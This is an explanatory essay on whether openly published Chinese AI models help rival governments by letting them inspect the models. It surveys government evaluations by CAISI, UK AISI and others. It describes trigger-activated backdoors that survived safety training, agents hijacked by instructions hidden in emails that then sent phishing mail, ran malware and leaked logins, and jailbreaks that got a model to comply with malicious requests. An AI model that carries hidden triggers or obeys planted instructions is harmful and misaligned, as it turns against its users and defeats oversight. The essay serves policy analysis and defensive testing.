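# Does the open release of foreign AI models help national security by letting governments inspect them?

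## What is an open-weight model, and what is a backdoor in one?

Companies in China publish many of their strongest AI models for anyone to download, and businesses, researchers and public bodies in other countries run them. People disagree about whether this helps or harms those countries' national security. The argument that it helps is that a government with a complete copy of a rival's model can test it, examine its internal workings and search it for hidden behaviour, which it cannot do with a model that stays on the rival's own computers. The value of this inspection depends on what the developer publishes and what could be hidden in the model.

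### What the developer publishes and what it keeps

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, has two parts, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The weights are large tables of numbers, and the code uses them to turn an input into an output. The code converts text into numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

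Models behave differently from one another almost entirely because their weights differ. To set the weights, the developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text and adjusts them after each batch to make the right continuation slightly more probable. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of openly published language models, reports that R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. No programmer wrote any of those numbers, and a person who read through them would learn almost nothing about what the model does.

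A model is open-weight when its developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, use and modify. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's app or API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Outsiders can only send requests to the model, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the developer prohibits, mediates or oversees any attempt to alter how it works.

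Unlike an open-weight model, a fully open-source model comes with its training data and the code used to train it. Few developers publish these. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that without them, nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch. An open-weight release is roughly like a finished piece of ordinary software that anyone may run and patch, but without the source code that would show how its developers built it.

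People often say "open source" when they mean only that a model's weights are available. None of the Chinese models at the centre of the American debate is fully open-source. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others publish the weights but withhold the training data, as Nikkei Asia reported in August 2026 in an article republished by KrASIA. An inspector therefore gets the finished model but no record of how it was made.

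Open release helps inspectors because a downloaded copy of a model stays the same, while the developer of a closed model can change it at any time. Licences rarely prevent inspection. Meinhardt and colleagues found Chinese developers moving to more permissive terms, with DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 both under standard licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

### The developers

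Four Chinese model families come up often. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, is the best known abroad. Its R1 model alarmed investors so much that the American chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes Qwen in a wide range of sizes, some small enough to run on a laptop. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi, and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, publishes GLM. Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax also release open models, and Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations openly releasing powerful ones.

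The leading open models are two to five months behind closed models with similar scores, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The gap is much wider in some fields. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

According to Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the previous year, more than those of any other country. Downloads are a crude measure of use. Lambert and Brand explain that the site counts any request for a model's files, so automated testing systems that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the total. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts only once. The figure shows that Chinese models have spread, but not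 who depends on them or for what.

### What an examiner can do at each level of access

Specialists in AI auditing classify tests by how much access to the model they require. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test also reads or alters the weights and the model's internal activity, which is the set of intermediate numbers it computes between question and answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a category for "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The table below adapts this scheme to the Chinese models.

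| Access | What an examiner can do | What stays out of view | Who has it for the leading Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query through an API | Run standard tests; try to provoke bad answers, by hand or with automated search | Everything between question and answer, including any filters the host adds | Any customer |
| Run the weights locally | Run the same tests in private and in any number, on a copy that does not change; see the probability of each possible next word | Why the model answers as it does | Anyone with the hardware |
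| Read and alter the weights | Trace internal activity; use it to guide attacks; retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities | What the developer trained it on, and why | Anyone with the hardware and the expertise |
| See the training data | Look for planted examples; trace a fault to its source | Whatever the developer leaves out of the disclosure | The developer |

The same download lets an examiner run a model or read its weights, depending on the examiner's skill and tools. Casper and colleagues argue that a language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it fully by asking it questions, so black-box testers, who only run the model, must guess which questions to ask. Guessing is a poor way to find a behaviour that someone has carefully hidden. A developer who knows what the tests contain can also change the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying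 fault.

White-box methods replace some of the guessing with calculation. An examiner who has the weights can compute which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a given bad result, make that change, and repeat. The examiner can also train the model further on a small set of new examples, which is called fine-tuning, to see whether this brings out an ability that the model never showed under questioning.

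*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what evidence an AI audit needs, treats black-box testing as the indispensable minimum because it shows how the system actually behaves and does not require great technical skill. That seems right, if incomplete. An examiner who finds an odd pattern in the weights still has to run the model to learn whether the pattern does anything.

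An open-weight release does not include the training data, shown in the bottom row of the table. CSET observes that access to training data may help to explain a model's outputs. The data would also be the most direct evidence of a hidden behaviour, since someone would have planted the behaviour there.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, sets it off. The trigger can be a word, a date, the user's identity or some other cue.

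Suppose the maker of a cooking assistant, as a joke, adds a few hundred examples to its training data in which every request containing the words "harvest moon" gets a recipe for pumpkin soup. Training fits the weights to these examples along with all the others. The finished assistant gives sound advice on bread and curry, and a tester who asks it ten thousand ordinary questions finds nothing odd. But a user who asks for a harvest moon birthday cake gets a recipe for pumpkin soup. The rule exists only as slight shifts spread across a great many weights, so no file contains a line like "if harvest moon, then soup".

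Governments worry that a model could have a backdoor that makes it write code with a security flaw when a prompt names a particular ministry.

Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that such a backdoor was "theoretically possible" but that he knew of no documented instance, according to KrASIA. He also said that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment that Microsoft describes. Researchers at the American developer Anthropic planted a trigger in a model, and a range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour. The technique therefore works in the laboratory, and the lack of known cases elsewhere may mean that nobody has tried it or that nobody has detected it.

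Anyone, not just the original developer, can train a backdoor into a published model and upload the result as a derivative model, which is a model made by further training, compressing or merging a published one. 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen alone, and a government that inspects only the original has not inspected those.

### Four dangers that go by one name

In public debate, "backdoor" can mean at least four different things, and a tool that finds one can be useless for finding the others.

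The most familiar kind of backdoor is malicious code in a model's files, which is unrelated to what the model has learned. Developers have long distributed weights in a format called pickle. To load a pickle file, a computer follows instructions that rebuild the model in memory. An attacker can add instructions that run on the victim's machine before anyone uses the model. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* warns users of this danger and mentions safetensors, a simpler format for storing weights.

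This is the only one of the four dangers that a normal software scanner can catch, because there is code to find. Scanners sometimes miss it, however. The security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose files held malicious code that the site's own scanner had not flagged as unsafe. *DITTO* (2026), a paper that presents a new scanner for pickle files, describes a mechanism in the format that existing scanners cannot follow accurately.

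The fear that a Chinese model will send its users' data to Beijing is partly a fear of backdoors. Kyle Miller, an analyst at CSET, told Nikkei Asia that this "simply cannot happen" with an open model on the user's own infrastructure, KrASIA reports. Miller is right about the weights alone, since a table of numbers cannot open a network connection. But malicious code packaged with the weights could open one, and so could a model working as an agent if its operator has given it tools that reach the internet. The fear has a much firmer basis when people use the developer's own app or API, because their requests then go to the developer's computers.

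Models can also have ordinary security weaknesses that nobody planted. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around the refusals with cleverly worded prompts, which is called jailbreaking. With open weights, they can also fine-tune the refusals away at little cost. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for an innocent purpose, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. A software scanner can't detect this kind of weakness because nobody has inserted code into the files. Testers look for it by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed. A model that is easily broken this way is a poor choice for sensitive work, but its weakness is not evidence that anyone meant harm.

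A backdoor planted in the weights also gets past a software scanner. According to the security company Trend Micro, the only difference between a clean model and a malicious one may be a subtle change in the numbers that make up the weights, which is nearly impossible to spot by conventional scanning or reverse engineering. Researchers have built other search tools that run the model and measure what happens inside it, and these tools need access to the weights.

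Conditional behaviour can also arise without anyone planting it as a trap. Microsoft acknowledges that "benign failures" in building a model, as well as malicious tampering, can make it behave normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions. In a Chinese model, censorship is an obvious possible cause. China's rules for generative AI focus heavily on controlling content, as Özcan and colleagues note. A developer that trains its model to avoid certain political subjects may end up with one that also does worse work, or refuses to do it, when such a subject comes up in an unrelated task.

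A software scanner cannot detect this either. A behavioural test may reveal it if the tester happens to mention the right subject, but the result would look much the same whether the cause was sabotage, compliance with censorship rules or an accident of the training data. The best evidence for telling these causes apart is in data the developers have not released.

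## What is the case that open release helps the governments of rival states?

In July 2026 officials in Washington were considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and on 27 July it put the weights online. Some of those who opposed a ban pointed out that outsiders can examine an open model. They rarely explained how this would help a government. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

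1. Developers in a rival state publish models that are close to the best they have.
2. A government that has a model's weights can learn things about it that it could not learn through the developer's service.
3. The government, or someone it trusts, does this work soon enough to act on the results.
4. What it learns about the published copy also holds for the versions that matter, which are those that companies at home run and those that the rival state uses.
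5. The rival's models would affect the country's security even if the developers kept the weights to themselves.

If all this is true, open release leaves a government better informed about a danger it would face anyway, and so better able to deal with it. This argument covers only inspection, so a government would still have to weigh the benefit against the help the same release gives attackers and the risk of depending on a rival's models.

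### Assurance, intelligence and shared evidence

Most immediately, open release lets a government check models that its country's own companies already use. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that Airbnb has a chatbot that runs on Qwen and that the software company Cursor built a coding agent on Kimi (Cotton, 2026). Defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write software for the Pentagon. Because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, publishes the model, the government can test how safe the code it writes is without Moonshot's help.

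A government can also learn from a rival's open model what that rival can build and field. Some of this takes only arithmetic. At one byte per weight, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's R1 fill about 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than a small drone can carry. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that Chinese military researchers also judged R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. Other questions, such as how well a model plans a cyberattack, require testing, which an analyst can do with the weights.

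The remaining benefit is that allies can check the evidence for themselves. Two governments that download the same model can confirm that their copies match by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any digit in the file changes. If their test results then differ, the cause must be how they tested. CSET suggested early in 2024 that an open ecosystem might give all states a "common and more transparent baseline" for assessing AI, though it had an American-led ecosystem in mind. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* in August 2026, a former State Department official applied much the same idea to Chinese models, calling for the United States and its close partners to run standing joint assessments because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the resulting restrictions as American protectionism.

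### Who makes the argument, and who grants part of it

The supporters' best-known statement is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, had signed by 3 August. The signatories write that open weights let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine how models behave and find their vulnerabilities, whereas closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The letter does not mention China, and the inspectors it describes are researchers and developers, not governments. It supports the general claim that openness helps people find faults, but does not extend that claim to national security.

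Many signatories also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from closed models. But OpenAI still signed, so commercial interest does not explain every signature.

People sometimes confuse this letter with one that Y Combinator, which funds startups, and 178 other founders and companies sent two days earlier. According to the Atlantic Council, the startups wanted to keep using Chinese models and were concerned mainly with cost and competition rather than inspection.

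The think tank Brookings comes closer to the security argument in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), which says open systems are "open to scrutiny by anyone and easier to evaluate", while only a closed model's own developer examines its inner workings. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that American authorities allow any model onto the market, including Chinese ones, if it passes tests for cyber risk, biological risk and loss of human control. The article cites the US government's preliminary analysis of Kimi K3 as a sign that such reviews are feasible, but concedes that China might not want to submit its models. Open weights solve part of that problem because testers can download a published model without its developer's cooperation, though only once everyone else can download it too.

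The critics accept much of this case. The former State Department official agrees that Chinese open models "can be inspected, fine-tuned, and run entirely on American hardware", but adds, "That is true, but it is not enough", because the models are complex and the risks are large. Yet the first remedy the official proposes is more testing, with public results, so the dispute is over whether inspection is sufficient. The same official wrote *Red Lines* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report describes advanced AI systems as "the clearest window into China's AI ecosystem", which comes close to conceding the intelligence benefit, although the phrase also covers closed systems.

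Cotton is more doubtful. He warns that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". A commentary in War on the Rocks likewise says that models with tens of billions of weights "cannot be easily inspected for anomalies". These are reasons not to rely on an inspection that finds nothing, but they give no reason to think that a government would learn more from a model it could not download.

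Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the industry letter in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He agrees with much of it but rejects the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He wants safety testing to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. If governments achieved that, open release would add much less to what they could learn about a model. But he says such testing would have to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party's participation. Until then, a foreign government that wants to study a Chinese model mostly has to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

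### Do developers publish their best, and does anyone look?

Chinese developers currently publish most of their strongest models, but not all. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and that Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Alibaba did the same with the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 earlier in 2026, then returned to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks business reasons are the most likely explanation. A foreign government that relied on published weights would therefore have been unable for a time to inspect the best model from one of China's largest AI developers, probably because of a business decision.

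There is better evidence that weights allow work that an API does not. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights. These were research papers rather than security audits, but the auditors' white-box methods need the same access. Secrecy gives governments another reason to want their own copy. CNAS recommends that the Department of Energy set up a classified programme of adversarial testing for Chinese models. Testers could not safely send classified prompts to a server in Hangzhou, and even unclassified prompts would show the developer what the testers were worried about.

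Supporters can still overstate the difference between open and closed models. KrASIA reports that Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, calls closed models black boxes, partly because nobody outside the company knows what data went into them or how it shaped their behaviour. Much the same is true of Chinese open-weight models, except for what their developers choose to describe.

In practice, the weakest premise has been that governments will inspect the models in time. The former State Department official saw the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examine DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because the department's leadership could not decide what to do with them. Anyone could download the weights during that time. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began work in 2023, published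 findings only on American systems until 2026. When the two bodies tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, they published within days, so the earlier delays were not technical. The official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models.

American developers now voluntarily give the US government access to frontier models 30 days before release under its newest programme, but the programme covers only closed models, according to *AI Confusion*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis.

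### The published model and the one that matters

The model that affects a country's security may differ from the one its government inspected, even when the model is used within that country. Brookings reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff investigated with a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. This compression stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model faster but may make it less precise. A government that had tested Z.ai's original would therefore have tested different weights. Cursor's agent is built on Kimi, so testing Kimi alone would not show how the agent behaves.

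A developer's own service can also differ from the model it released. The developer may add filters, insert hidden instructions before the user's question, or update the model without publishing the update. A government that tests the download then learns little about what users of the developer's app receive. It could put the same questions to both, but differences might come from the filters rather than the weights.

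The gap is widest for military use. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents, over about six months, in which China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. PLA experts describe DeepSeek as a reasoning core that they would extend with modules for particular military fields. According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on a more thorough adaptation in December 2024. The institute proposed training a military model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources, and foreign inspectors will not be able to download that model.

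Analysts can still learn about such derivatives from the published original. Further training on military data would probably preserve much of the original's skill and some of its faults. Chinese researchers have complained that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes produces unstable or risky tactical suggestions, such as overly aggressive choices of target. American analysts can download V3 and look for the same fault. Cheung and Lau report that some PLA analysts fear the openness of these systems invites "adversarial manipulation", which suggests that an enemy could learn something about the military version from the public one.

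Amodei writes that the most dangerous model "may be one that is trained in secret" and given only to the PLA and the Ministry of State Security. Published models would then show only the minimum that China can do. A separate secret model may be less likely than a private adaptation of a published one, because training a leading model from scratch uses far more computing power than adapting an existing one. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China has 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. A country so short of chips would find it hard to build one leading model for the public and another for the army. This inference would weaken if China obtained more chips.

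### What would happen without open release?

The value of inspection also depends on what would have happened if Chinese developers had not released their weights. If American companies had used the same models through the developers' own services, their data would have gone to China, the developers could have changed the models at any time, and CAISI could have tested the models only by sending them prompts. Compared with that, open weights clearly improve both assurance and intelligence.

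If nobody at home had used the models, the government would have needed no assurance about them. Being able to check a risky product is no gain for a country that would otherwise not have had it. Only the intelligence benefit would remain, because the PLA would presumably be adapting DeepSeek's models even if American startups didn't use them, and foreign analysts would still learn from having a copy.

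Many American companies probably use Chinese models because the weights are open. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, has said that a Chinese company must publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". If he is right, open release created much of the exposure that inspection is supposed to reduce. But some customers do accept a Chinese API. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot's revenue from its paid service has tripled since it released Kimi K3. The assurance from inspection is a real benefit for users who would have chosen the models anyway, but nobody has measured how many such users there are.

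### Beijing and third countries can inspect too

Any government can download a published model, so China gains the same kind of access to American ones. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* recounted in late 2024 that researchers with ties to the PLA had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese scholars also make the inspection argument from China's side. These scholars argue that a country relying on foreign closed models makes its critical systems depend on models it cannot inspect, and that only a government that holds the weights can test a model offline on classified data.

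For now, the United States gains more than China from inspecting the other's models, because many of China's best models are open and American companies release only their weaker ones. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that China loses little by publishing its models, because the United States, the only country able to run them at a threatening scale, already has stronger ones. If American companies published models as good as their closed ones, as some supporters of open weights hope, Chinese analysts could inspect them in the same way.

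Third countries can inspect the open models of both sides, and several already build on both. Sharma notes that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use a mix of American and Chinese models as their base. Third-country governments have less legal power over OpenAI or Anthropic than Washington does, and CEPA points out that America's allies cannot see the benchmarks Washington uses to test closed models. These governments can study a downloaded Chinese model more closely than a closed American one, and test it on the issues that matter to them. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, found that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

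## What have governments learned by testing Chinese open models?

Most of the published government tests of Chinese open models come from CAISI. They measure how capable the models are, how easily attackers can misuse them and how closely their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Britain, Japan and Estonia have also published findings. CAISI usually downloaded the weights and ran the models itself, but it could have done most of this testing through an API, because it was giving the models tasks and scoring their answers. Looking for a planted backdoor would require a different kind of test, and none of the main reports describes such a test.

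### DeepSeek's security and censorship

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes the report CAISI published on 30 September 2025 as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. CAISI tested R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

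The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, summarizes the main results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models tested, on almost every benchmark. It solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. DeepSeek's low prices were also misleading, because one American model did similar work for 35% less on average.

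The security results were worse. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

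On censorship, Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers. The rate for the American models was 2 to 3%.

CAISI ran all three DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, although these tests used only inputs and outputs. The download did show that the censorship is in the weights because, as Ticong points out, a model running on CAISI's computers has no DeepSeek filter in front of it. A tester using DeepSeek's own service could not have ruled out such a filter.

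The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department, and readers abroad might reasonably wonder whether politics affected the findings. Anyone can check some of the findings by downloading the same three models and repeating the public benchmarks, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests that CAISI keeps private.

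### The same question in four languages

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at that point, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. To test for censorship, CAISI asked it politically sensitive questions in several languages and measured how often it went along with party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

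The model's answers depended on the language of the question, which is a form of conditional behaviour. CAISI found this without looking inside the model, and could have found it through an API. But the testers had to think of varying the language, and they would have missed most of the effect if they had tested only in English.

The former State Department official who wrote about CAISI's delays claims in Just Security that CAISI has found each new Chinese model to be more closely aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, in English and other languages as well as Mandarin. Kimi K2 Thinking does not fit that pattern. CAISI's published findings on two later models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, include no censorship test, so they can't support the claim either.

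The same official reports Estonia's finding that R1 distorts facts about the Baltic states, but gives no figures. Estonia's foreign intelligence service would have needed only to read the model's answers. Still, the finding addresses something that CAISI's censorship tests did not, since those check for Chinese talking points. A government that wants to know how a model describes its region will probably have to write the questions itself.

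### How far behind are the models?

In spring 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results showed it performing on par with American models that were about two months old.

To get a single figure from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

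σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared V4's ability with that of American models over time. On CAISI's scale V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

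The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

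V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, the opposite of what it had found for V3.1.

The US and UK governments then tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable on cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, using a different set of 70 short cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI concluded that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

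The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. It is also the kind of shared evidence that supporters of open release hope for, though both institutes could have bought access to GLM-5.2 through an API.

### A score that rose from 0.61 to 8.34

A test by Japan's AI Safety Institute showed that such a measurement can go badly wrong and that testers can correct it. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the institute's test of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The institute used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and a scoring tool runs the code and awards up to 16 points.

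GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, mainly affecting how the model's earlier reasoning is passed back to it. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 3.37 and Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8 at 5.22.

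Outside figures suggest the second result is about right. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai reported 8.70 and CAISI reported about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers mostly allowed one. For GLM-5.2, the corrected Japanese score is 21.0% of the available points, close to the 21.4% CAISI had measured.

If the institute had published its first number, it would have told Japanese companies that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless. The institute itself warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it. To avoid the same mistake, CAISI first reproduces some of the developer's published scores to confirm that it has set the model up correctly.

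The institute's conclusions also went out of date quickly. On 2 October, it reported that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread only to a limited extent among open models. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 in August.

### Hijacking and refusals in GLM-5.2

Not all Chinese models share DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

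GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require working attack code but don't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. CAISI had the weights but did not test a version with the refusals removed. Doing so would have shown what a determined attacker could get from the model, and this is one test that a government needs the weights to run.

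### Kimi K3, before the weights came out

The fastest government evaluation seems not to have relied on open weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026, and the American and British institutes published their joint note on 23 July. The weights followed on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The institutes must therefore have tested a copy on someone else's computers, unless Moonshot gave them the weights early, which the note does not suggest.

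UK AISI and CAISI (2026) write that "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup" led them to run only a selection of cyber tests, but they do not name the host. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. K3 performed well below the strongest American models on ExploitBench and in a simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI planned to run its fuller set of tests on K3 once the weights were public.

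Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a similar delay in August, when Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A government that wants to warn people before a dangerous model becomes impossible to recall has to test it during such a delay, without the weights.

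### What the downloaded copies added

In the tests CAISI has published, having the weights mainly helped by letting it control the test conditions. CAISI says that tests through the developers' own APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Because it ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, CAISI knew exactly which version it was testing. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve that one to its customers.

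Running the model locally also kept the tests private. CAISI's automated search for hijacking attacks tries one attack after another and keeps the best. If CAISI had run this search through Z.ai's service, Z.ai could have collected the attacks and trained its next model to resist those specific attacks. PortBench would lose its value in the same way if its tasks leaked. CAISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which requires trust that it doesn't need to place in DeepSeek.

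A cooperative developer can sometimes give testers more access than a public API does. When CAISI measured the abilities of the closed American models, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. Chinese developers seem unlikely to give foreign testers the same access, which makes open weights more useful to those testers.

White-box research depends most on weights. UK AISI says its Model Transparency team does some safety research that requires weights. None of the evaluations of Chinese models described here reports white-box results.

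### Has any government looked for backdoors?

In 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and to assess the security weaknesses that come with using an adversary's AI. The government has since renamed the center, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists among its duties assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".

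CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 do not describe any search for backdoors, and neither does the joint note on Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report gives the most detail on method, and its chapter on agent security covers outsiders who plant instructions in a user's email, but not anything Z.ai might have planted in the model. A backdoor that activated only when a prompt named a particular ministry would not change any of the report's scores.

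Some tests could in theory set off a trigger by chance. In these reports, CAISI comes closest to looking for one on purpose when it tests Kimi K2 Thinking in different languages. CrowdStrike, a private security company, has gone further and tested whether politically sensitive words in a prompt affect the code that R1 writes.

American agencies may have secretly searched for backdoors. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations but also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which would have good reason not to disclose such a search. An unpublished search could protect the government's own systems, but it would do little for a company deciding whether to build on Kimi, or for an ally that wants to check the result.

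The former State Department official says testing standards should cover several things that are "all measurable", including the presence of backdoors. CAISI has published measurements for jailbreaks and hijacking, but it has not yet published any attempt to measure backdoors.

### Delays and money

Publication has become much faster since R1, whose results sat inside the Commerce Department for months.

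| Model | Released | Government results published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

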